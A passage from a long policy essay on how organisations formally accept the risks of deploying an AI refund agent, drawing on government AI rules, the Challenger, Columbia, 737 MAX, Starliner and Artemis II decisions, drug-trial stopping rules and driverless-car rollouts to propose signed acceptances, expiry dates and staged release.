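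It is hard to tell how often agencies use waivers. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, March 2026) compared the plans of four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to have none. The memorandum requires agencies without waivers to publish that fact, so outsiders should be able to tell which agencies have none and which haven't disclosed them, but for two of the four they couldn't. The paper also cites a 2023 study that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules, so a requirement to publish waivers is weak evidence that agencies publish them.

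### A margin for error

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and comparing each model's risks with those criteria before deciding whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model.

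The criteria need a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that users bypass or switch off. Developers must also explain, in a report on the model, why they are proceeding. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report goes to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market.

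A margin is useful only if the threshold is measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds used words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The scores measure written commitments, so a developer's practice might be better or worse. But if the policy never specifies how much harm is severe, an outsider can't check whether the developer left any margin below the threshold.

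The retailer tolerates wrong refunds in up to 1.25% of requests, and its 10,000 trials gave an upper limit of about 1.2%. The agent still qualifies if the grader misses one wrong refund in 25, but if it misses one in ten, the upper limit rises to about 1.33%, which is over the threshold. The retailer could re-mark more of the sample to learn how many wrong refunds the grader misses, or assume from the start that it misses one in ten and tell the accepting official that the agent has not yet met the requirement.

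### Objecting and blocking

Organisations often require a review before anyone signs but don't specify what happens if the reviewer disagrees. Under M-25-21, the reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment and to the person accepting the risk, who can sign even if the reviewer objects.

The military standard gives more power to the user representative, who speaks for the people who will use the system. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. This person must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, and must hold a rank equivalent to the accepting official's. Equal rank matters because a subordinate may be reluctant to veto the boss's decision. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto in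 the AI developers' policies.

Someone who can object to a release but not block it may write a frank report that everyone ignores. But someone with a veto might use it too often, since people may blame them for a bad release and rarely for the benefits lost by blocking a release. If five people have vetoes, each may also rely on the other four to look closely.

For the refund agent, the fraud team could object in writing to anything, and the director would have to answer in the record. The head of privacy could block the release, but only over disclosures, and would have to say what evidence would lift the block. If the chief executive can overrule the block, the record should include any decision to do so, with the chief executive's name.

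### A record for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has added a check that an order belongs to the signed-in customer. It now wants the agent to handle 100 requests a day for 30 days, or 3,000 in all. The project manager drafts this acceptance for the operations director.

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may decide 100 randomly chosen refund requests a day for 30 days. |
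| Configuration | The named model version and instructions, access to one order at a time, payments of up to £200, and signed-in customers on the retailer's own website. |
| Known hazards | Wrong refunds: up to 1.2% of requests, or 36 in the period, costing £2,160. Disclosures: up to 6 in 10,000 requests, or about 1.8 in the period, costing £9,000, with harm to customers that money may not repair. Wrongful refusals: no estimate. |
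| Where unknown hazards may lie | Disputes that last several days, customers who send their own AI agents, and people who share an account. |
| Missing evidence | Any trials of those three situations, and ordinary disclosure trials run since the retailer added the account check. |
| Why it is missing | The vendor ran its 5,000 trials before the check existed. The retailer has few records of long disputes and none of customers' agents. Nobody thought of shared accounts until last week. |
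| Safeguards | The account check, a cap of £5,000 on each day's payments, staff who read every conversation by the next working day, and a button that sends the customer to a person. |
| Dissent | The fraud team expects organised fraudsters to take more than a month to find the agent, so a clean month will reveal little about them. The director replies that the cap limits the loss and that a renewal will need new evidence. |
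| Signatory | The operations director, who may accept losses of up to £200,000. The head of privacy agrees on disclosures. |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or as soon as the configuration changes. |
| Stopping rule | One confirmed disclosure, or 50 wrong refunds. |

The configuration comes early in the record because the rest applies only to that version of the agent. The military standard requires the government to keep the configuration, and the documents behind the decision, for the life of the system. The vendor's 5,000 trials came before the account check, so the disclosure figure is only a planning estimate. The check narrows what the agent can see, so it is unlikely to increase disclosures, but nobody has confirmed this.

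Since nobody can list unknown hazards, the project manager can instead list the situations nobody has examined. If the form covers only known hazards, an author who has examined very little can fill it in quickly, and the agent will seem safe.

The reasons for the gaps show the director which ones to accept. The gap in real conversations with customers' AI agents is acceptable because the retailer can't easily collect any until some turn up. The gap on shared accounts exists because nobody thought of it, which doesn't justify going without the evidence. The retailer could run 300 trials with shared accounts, and staff could check them in five hours at one minute each. The director should send the draft back and sign only when those results are in.

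The record should list only safeguards that already work, with evidence that they do. The daily cap should be set in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, because the agent might ignore an instruction to stop at £5,000. Reading 100 conversations a day at a minute each takes 100 minutes, so the project manager should name the people who will do it.

The record should give any objection in the objector's own words, with the director's answer beside it. A project manager summarising the objection could easily turn "a clean month will reveal little" into "some concerns about fraud". The record should also show in figures that the director has the authority to accept the risk. The agent can pay out at most £5,000 a day, or £150,000 over the 30 days, which is within the director's limit. Law and contracts, not the record, determine who is liable if something goes wrong.

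An expiry date means that somebody has to review the acceptance. Without one, the acceptance can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or people can start to treat a period without incidents as proof of safety, as managers in spaceflight have done. The military standard also requires a new acceptance when new information reveals a hazard or changes the known level of risk. The retailer's stopping rule is stricter, because one disclosure ends the release even though the planning estimate allows for nearly two.

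### Risks nobody has characterised

One argument against the practice is that nobody can accept a risk that nobody has characterised, because accepting something means agreeing to it knowingly. The military standard requires acceptance before exposing anyone to "known" hazards, and without a severity and a likelihood, the matrix can't be used to determine the level of risk or who must sign. An official who signs for whatever the agent may do takes responsibility without knowing the risks.

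The best reply is that people can knowingly accept a possible loss up to a known limit without knowing how likely it is. A shopkeeper who leaves a new assistant with £200 in the till doesn't know how honest the assistant is, but knows how much money is at stake. Similarly, the director knows that the agent can pay out no more than £150,000 in refunds, even if every payment is wrong for a reason nobody has foreseen.

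The military rule for software is similar. Assessors who can't estimate the probability of failure can still judge how bad the failure could be and how much control the software has. If required work on the most critical software hasn't been done, someone senior has to accept the gap as a high risk.

This reply depends on the limit holding, because the £150,000 no longer caps the loss if the agent can reach a second payment account. The reply also covers disclosures only partly. The agent will handle 3,000 requests and can open only one order at a time, which limits how many people it can expose, but nobody can cap the harm that might follow from disclosing one address. The director would therefore know roughly how many people could be harmed, but not how badly.

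I think the argument succeeds against an acceptance that sets no limit on the harm, or one where a single act could do unlimited harm. It is much weaker against the draft's treatment of wrong refunds. Developers of general-purpose models are in a worse position than the retailer because they can't put a daily cap on everything their customers might do. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their officials may also have little idea where the gaps are.

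### Risks to people outside the firm

The other argument is that a firm has no right to accept risks on other people's behalf. The director can accept the risk of losing the retailer's £60, but the customer's privacy belongs to the customer. The federal official who accepts risk for individuals and the nation at least works for a government that voters can remove. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

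A defender can reply that every business puts outsiders at some risk without asking them. A delivery van might hit a pedestrian, and the retailer's staff sometimes read out the wrong customer's details. If the retailer needed consent from everyone it put at risk, it couldn't employ staff to handle refunds either.

This seems right, but the retailer still can't choose whatever level of risk it likes. If the defence of the agent is that staff also make mistakes, the agent should disclose data no more often than they do. Suppose an audit finds that staff disclose data in 2 of every 10,000 requests. The vendor's trials can't rule out a rate three times as high. Supporting the claim that the agent is no worse than staff would take 15,000 clean trials, far fewer than the 300,000 needed for the retailer's original target.

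Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The principle is much easier to defend when the same people bear both risks. The retailer might use it to argue that fewer wrong refunds make up for the agent's extra disclosures, but the retailer would get the savings while its customers suffered the disclosures.

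The retailer could also let customers choose whether to use the agent, as M-25-21 requires for federal pilots where possible. The button that sends a customer to a person does this cheaply, and it answers part of the objection for customers worried about how the agent will treat their own claims. It doesn't protect the neighbour whose order number a customer types in, because the neighbour may never have contacted the agent and so had no chance to choose. The limit on disclosures therefore has to come from a regulator or from a comparison, such as with the staff's record, and the head of privacy should hold the retailer to it.

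## How signed acceptances failed in spaceflight and aviation

The retailer's draft acceptance expires after 30 days, and somebody must then decide whether to renew it. NASA managers repeatedly faced a similar decision about a seal on the space shuttle's booster rockets. They kept approving flights until the seal failed in January 1986, destroying Challenger and killing the seven people on board.

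### Challenger

The space shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the hot gas in. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the joint opened during a pressure test in 1977, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two more warnings, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

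By December 1982, Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. NASA's rules required a backup in systems of this kind, so the joint needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He told the Commission that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Officially, the joint no longer had a dependable backup, but several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, a belief nobody had written into the waiver.

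Rings had been coming back from flights damaged since November 1981. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. That left a margin of about 5%. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had held, but the gas had started to erode it too.

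Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or showed why it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each flight, six times in a row before Challenger. His main reason was that Marshall now checked the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which would expose a ring that could not seal. But the check also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Nozzle joints showed problems on 12% of flights at the original pressure, 56% after one increase and 88% after another. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew the check could cause damage.

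In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Marshall had asked Thiokol to tidy up old entries. Asked why he had requested the closure, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the closure, that staff had entered it by mistake on 23 January 1986, and that this was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. The mistake can't fully explain the omission, because the main review took place on 15 January. The readiness certificates that Thiokol and Mulloy signed that month did not mention O-rings, and the Rogers Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the six waivers.

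On the evening of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. On a conference call, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching, and its programme manager, Joe Kilminster, signed a fax saying so.

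Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. On the night before the Challenger launch, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove this because, as the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, earlier seals had been damaged without failing. If a cold joint fails one time in five, no engineer can prove that the next one will fail, but the risk is still too high to launch a crew.

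The managers had better evidence than they used. When they discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The full record shows damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait.

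When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did so aloud. At about five the next morning, Mulloy told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that they had resolved it. Lucas saw Kilminster's signed fax but did not know that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He later said that he would have objected if he had known.

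The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the longer process "the normalisation of deviance". People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book on the accident. Her explanation fits the waivers well, since managers could follow the procedure at every step and still accept damage that the original design did not allow for. It fits the engineers less well, because the damage had become normal mainly to the people who signed. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failure in one of the main joints could kill people, and by the end of the year a colleague thought the company should stop shipping motors.

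Mulloy also argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. None of those flights had launched with joints as cold as Challenger's, which were at about 31°F (−1°C).

### Columbia

NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. According to the investigators' summary on Spaceflight Now, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the wing through the damage.

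NASA had known about falling debris since Columbia's first flight in 1981. The design rules required that the tank shed none, but engineers had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles after that flight. They told managers that they would have had difficulty clearing it if they had known how much debris would fall. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that during the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager had cited a contractor's concern about foam as an example of how well the programme handled risk. NASA never met the requirement and never stopped flying because of that failure. Each safe landing made foam loss look more like a repair job than a threat to the crew.

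Safety staff could have challenged this. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the board found that safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". This is worse than accepting a risk on weak evidence, because later reviewers have nothing to check the decision against. The board also listed missing signals that might have changed managers' minds, including an analysis of trends, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article. Without that analysis, a manager who looks at one flight at a time can find every strike tolerable and not notice that strikes have become routine.

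The board asked NASA to put an independent engineering authority in charge of all technical requirements and waivers. One of its members told reporters, including Warwick of Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Mulloy had done that in 1985, when he imposed the launch constraint and then waived it himself. If the refund agent exceeds its limit of 50 wrong refunds in a month, the manager who wants to keep it live should not be the one to raise the limit to 70.

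### The Boeing 737 MAX

An outside authority can also wait too long. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a regulator that does not sell aircraft, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) dates the aircraft's two crashes to October 2018 (Lion Air flight 610) and March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines flight 302). The first killed all 189 people on board, and the second killed all 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

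Between the crashes, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines and carried out a formal risk analysis, using a method that forecasts how many accidents to expect if a fault goes uncorrected. The aircraft stayed in service. In its final report, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee discusses the analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety" and asks who knew about it. In a shorter report quoted by Good Morning America, the committee accuses both Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety. According to CBS News, the committee also faulted the FAA for not acting faster after the first crash. The FAA replied that it was already making improvements based on several reviews.

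A regulator has some reason to wait for investigators after a single crash, since it could ground a sound aircraft for a fault that lay elsewhere, but waiting is also a decision to accept the risk of another crash. The first crash came about 18 months after certification. As a very crude estimate, a steady rate of one crash every 18 months gives about a 24% chance of another within five months. The true chance was probably higher, because airlines were adding aircraft. Five months without a crash would therefore have been the most likely outcome even if the fault was as dangerous as it turned out to be.

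A forecast of accidents over a fleet's whole life can obscure this problem because it doesn't show how soon the next accident may come. An official who receives one has to decide whether a fix is needed and what to do until it is ready. Passengers carried the risk in the meantime. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to find a fault that discloses addresses, ask the vendor for a fix, and leave the agent running until the fix arrives.

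### Starliner

A recent failure at NASA killed nobody. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts for a test flight of eight to 14 days. Thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA decided not to bring the crew home in the capsule, which returned empty after 93 days in space. The astronauts were away for nine months.

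Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the investigators found hardware failures, cultural problems and gaps in qualification, the work of showing that equipment can do its job in flight. Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights had also run into trouble. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, held the agency responsible as well as Boeing. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in a statement that NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reproduces. A retailer that buys an agent from a vendor likewise shares responsibility once it approves the release.

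*Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers Challenger and Columbia. NASA announced this in February 2026, 20 months after launch. An organisation learns much more if it investigates this thoroughly before anyone dies, but 20 months is a long time to leave a near-disaster without its proper classification. NASA did, however, refuse to fly the crew home in Starliner, which shows that a programme can reverse an acceptance when new evidence comes in.

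### Artemis II

In 2022, NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I. Its heat shield is meant to burn away gradually during re-entry, but charred material broke off in 103 places. NASA decided to fly four astronauts on the next Orion with a heat shield of the same design. Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down safely nine days later.

The decision resembles the O-ring waivers because NASA again flew people on a critical part that had not behaved as designed. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, told CNN, "This is a deviant heat shield." He still thought NASA had the problem under control.

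NASA had spent about two years looking for the cause of the shield damage. Engineers sampled the shield and recreated the heating on the ground. They found that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it, because the material let too little gas escape and the capsule had re-entered in a long skip off the upper atmosphere. TechSpot reports that the review team agreed with this explanation. By contrast, when Challenger launched, Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing about how far the booster joint opened.

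NASA (2024) then announced that Orion would keep the shield already attached to it, but would make a shorter, steeper re-entry to spend less time in the harmful temperature range. Engineers also tested the structure beneath the shield and concluded that the crew would survive even if large parts of the shield failed. The agency told CNN that changing how it made the blocks of shield material would bring its own uncertainties. That is a fair argument, but NASA had an interest in accepting it because it already had a finished capsule and a launch date.

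This time, dissent reached the head of NASA. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, said that NASA was "playing Russian roulette" with the crew, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda to a review that lasted more than three hours. But Isaacman made clear at the start that he accepted the decision to fly, according to an account quoted by the blog Behind the Black. The meeting could explain the decision to a critic but was unlikely to change it. Camarda said afterward that he had watched the same reasoning that led to Challenger and Columbia, according to Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*.

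Artemis II's safe landing is weak evidence that the risk was low, because a flight with a one in ten chance of disaster would still land safely nine times out of ten. The condition of the heat shield is much better evidence. In October 2026, NASA reported nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, in line with pre-flight predictions. With only one flight on each trajectory, this strongly supports the new trajectory but does not prove that it works, despite NASA's claim, and the result applies only to re-entries like this one.

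The process for Artemis II differed from Challenger's. Before the launch, NASA had found a cause that outsiders accepted, reduced the crew's exposure to it and made a prediction that the flight could have contradicted. The people with authority to stop the flight also knew about the problem. The late review with Camarda was the weakest part of the process, and the flight's success doesn't change that. The process will be worse if NASA cites that success as a reason to discount the next critic.

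### What an auditor can look for

An auditor reading a file of signed acceptances usually lacks the expertise to tell whether each risk was worth taking. The auditor can still check the file for some patterns, though each of them could have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renews an acceptance without new evidence | Nothing relevant has changed | Compare the date of the latest test with the dates of configuration changes and incidents |
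| The file contains no refusals | Teams withdraw weak proposals before review | Ask for the withdrawn proposals and the drafts that officials sent back |
| The file contains no dissent | Everyone agreed | Ask the reviewers separately what they advised, then compare their answers with the file |
| The author cites past success as proof | Past conditions closely match the new ones | Count only the past cases that share the new conditions |
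| A limit rises after someone breaches it | New tests support the higher limit | Check who proposed the change, and whether they would have accepted that limit beforehand |
| Someone closes a problem without fixing it | The problem no longer matters | Ask what changed and who checked |

Suppose the retailer's file shows 40 proposals for AI agents and 40 approvals. If one proposal in ten deserved a refusal and the officials judged each case properly, the chance of their approving all 40 would be only about 1.5%. Either the proposals were unusually good, weak ones were withdrawn before review, or the signature has become a formality. The retailer should be able to tell which by checking the withdrawn drafts.

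People may be especially tempted to cite past success when the refund agent's acceptance first comes up for renewal. If the agent handles its 3,000 requests without a disclosure, that month by itself supports an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the disclosure rate. The vendor's 5,000 trials had already supported a tighter limit. The month would still be valuable if staff had read every conversation, because it adds real requests to the vendor's invented ones. But it wouldn't justify moving straight from 100 requests a day to 2,000. It also wouldn't show how the agent treats shared accounts if few of the customers had one.

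These signs come mostly from accidents, so they can't show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one. The shuttle programme flew with recurring O-ring damage for more than four years before it had an accident. An auditor who finds one sign has reason to read the file more closely, and several together would justify pausing renewals until someone independent has reviewed the evidence. Reviewers of the RAF's Nimrod assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for so long, which suggests that these checks are needed even when the file is thick.

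### How far AI agents are like spacecraft

The comparison with spaceflight and aviation is strongest on how organisations behave. A retailer can move its own limits, fail to pass an objection from one level of management to the next, or ask the head of privacy to prove that the agent will leak data. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in shared some of these features.

The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger, while the refund agent can handle 24 requests in about 17 minutes at full volume. The retailer can therefore measure wrong refunds every week and see a trend long before it becomes expensive. It can also switch the agent off between requests, whereas nobody could stop a solid-fuel booster once it was lit. The retailer so has less excuse than NASA had for renewing an acceptance without new evidence.

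In other ways, the retailer is worse off. Engineers could measure how a cold O-ring behaves and how gas moves through a heat shield, then predict the effect of a change. Nobody can explain as reliably why a language model misreads one clause of a refund policy, so the retailer would find it hard to repeat what NASA did for Artemis II. A vendor can also replace the model overnight, so an agent's past success may have come from a configuration that no longer exists. The booster joint's record misled people even though the joint stayed much the same from flight to flight.

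An AI agent's failures can also be harder to see. NASA recovered most of the boosters from the sea, took the joints apart and measured the O-rings, so it had physical evidence of the danger even though it misjudged the risk. The refund agent leaves only transcripts. If staff stop reading them after a first month without problems, the file will still show no disclosures even if the agent is making them.

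## Releasing in stages, with limits and stopping rules

The refund agent's tests leave out people who share an account, disputes that run for days and customers who send their own agents. The retailer could learn about all of these by giving the agent a small amount of real work while staff read every transcript. This limited release needs a stopping rule, which is a condition, set in advance, under which the retailer will pause or withdraw the agent. Drug companies have worked in stages for decades, and driverless-car companies have adopted the same approach, with mixed results.

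### Drug trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials before approval. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that doctors can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Doctors keep watching for harms after approval, because even phase 3 is too small to find rare ones. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 people taking it will include no such injury.

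The time between exposures matters as well as the number of people exposed. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had been safe in animals. All six became critically ill but survived. The interval was too short for the doctors to see the first man's reaction before dosing the others, and European guidance now tells researchers to leave an adequate interval after the first person. A retailer that reads each day's transcripts the next morning has a similar problem, because the agent keeps working overnight before anyone can spot a mistake.

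In large trials, an independent committee looks at the results at intervals and can recommend stopping. Each extra look raises the chance that a useless drug will appear to work. If the committee looked five times and declared success whenever the result passed the usual 5% test, a useless drug would pass about 14% of the time. Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under a common design, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial can stop at the first of five looks only for a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 times. By the last look, the threshold is about one in 25. Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

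In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients two drugs because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. Doctors already prescribed both drugs widely after heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors had assumed that this would prevent deaths.

### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed accelerated approval since 1992. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. This is the closest medical parallel to releasing an unvalidated AI agent, because it permits early use in return for later proof.

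The proof is often late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Some of those trials were recent and on schedule, but 35 of the 104 applications had at least one trial past its planned completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for at least five years after approval. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of these uses, although the FDA had given regular approval to 29 of the 46.

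Early access may still have been right despite these figures, because a patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to none. But the figures show how hard it is to take back a permission. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

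Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The retailer can go further by having the agent's permission end automatically on a fixed date. The agent then goes out of service if the evidence is missing, and nobody has to prove that it is harmful. Before the first customer uses the agent, the staff who will read transcripts should also have time for it in their schedules.

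### Driverless cars

Companies usually test a driverless car with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over. They restrict the car to certain streets and conditions, called its operational design domain, and extend these as evidence comes in. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began as a research project in 2009. It opened a public service without drivers in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). US motor insurers fund the institute.

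A safety driver helps only while paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous year.

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case from the company but sets no minimum mileage and no maximum crash rate. The company must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For the refund agent, one indicator could be the number of times it opens another customer's order, since the retailer claims in its safety case that the agent can't do this.

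Evidence from real driving accumulates slowly. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a driver. That is about half the rate of 4.06 per million miles that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers in Waymo's cities, but with so few crashes the upper limit on Waymo's true rate was 6.3, so it might have been worse than people. By the end of 2024, IIHS could study about 50 million driverless miles with 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million. The upper limit was then about 1.6, well below the human rate.

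By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five areas. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

Waymo chose the comparison, so its assumptions need checking. It assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so the figures may mostly show what automatic emergency braking can do. That is a good objection to a claim that Waymo drives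 better than an attentive person in a new car, but it is weaker if the question is whether Waymo's trips injure fewer people than the trips they replace.

The total can also hide a weak result in one place. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and have none about 15% of the time. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small. Even the full 271 million miles are too few to compare fatal crashes alone, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out.

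The comparison became possible only after release. Waymo calls the data retrospective and says it uses a safety case to judge whether the system is ready. The first passengers and pedestrians therefore depended on that judgement years before anyone could check it against a crash rate.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rate because it publishes its driverless mileage, which federal rules do not require. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, but could not calculate a rate without the mileage. Its researchers also had to read the crash reports one by one, which their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

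### Cruise loses its permit

In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

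The department said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise at first showed it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired a law firm, which later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

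The permit system worked in that an outside body could stop the cars within weeks, but it depended on the company to report what had happened. The retailer should get transcripts directly from its own systems, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's account of an incident.

The car also did much of the damage while carrying out an action meant to be safe. The refund agent's safe action is to pass a case to staff, and the retailer needs to test that too, because the agent could disclose one customer's details to another by copying the wrong customer into the handover email.

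### Five stages for the refund agent

The retailer could release its agent in five stages. The conditions for moving to the next stage are suggestions, and a retailer with other risks would choose different ones.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who bears the harm | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past cases | Mistakes on requests whose right answer is known | Nobody outside, if the agent can't reach payments or live records | Wrong refunds within 1.25%, and no repeat of a serious past failure |
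| Running unseen beside staff | The real mix of requests, and disagreements with staff | Customers, if the extra copies of their data leak | No drafted disclosure, and an explanation for each large disagreement |
| Suggesting decisions to staff | Whether staff notice bad suggestions | Customers, when staff miss a mistake | Staff catch nearly all the errors that the retailer plants |
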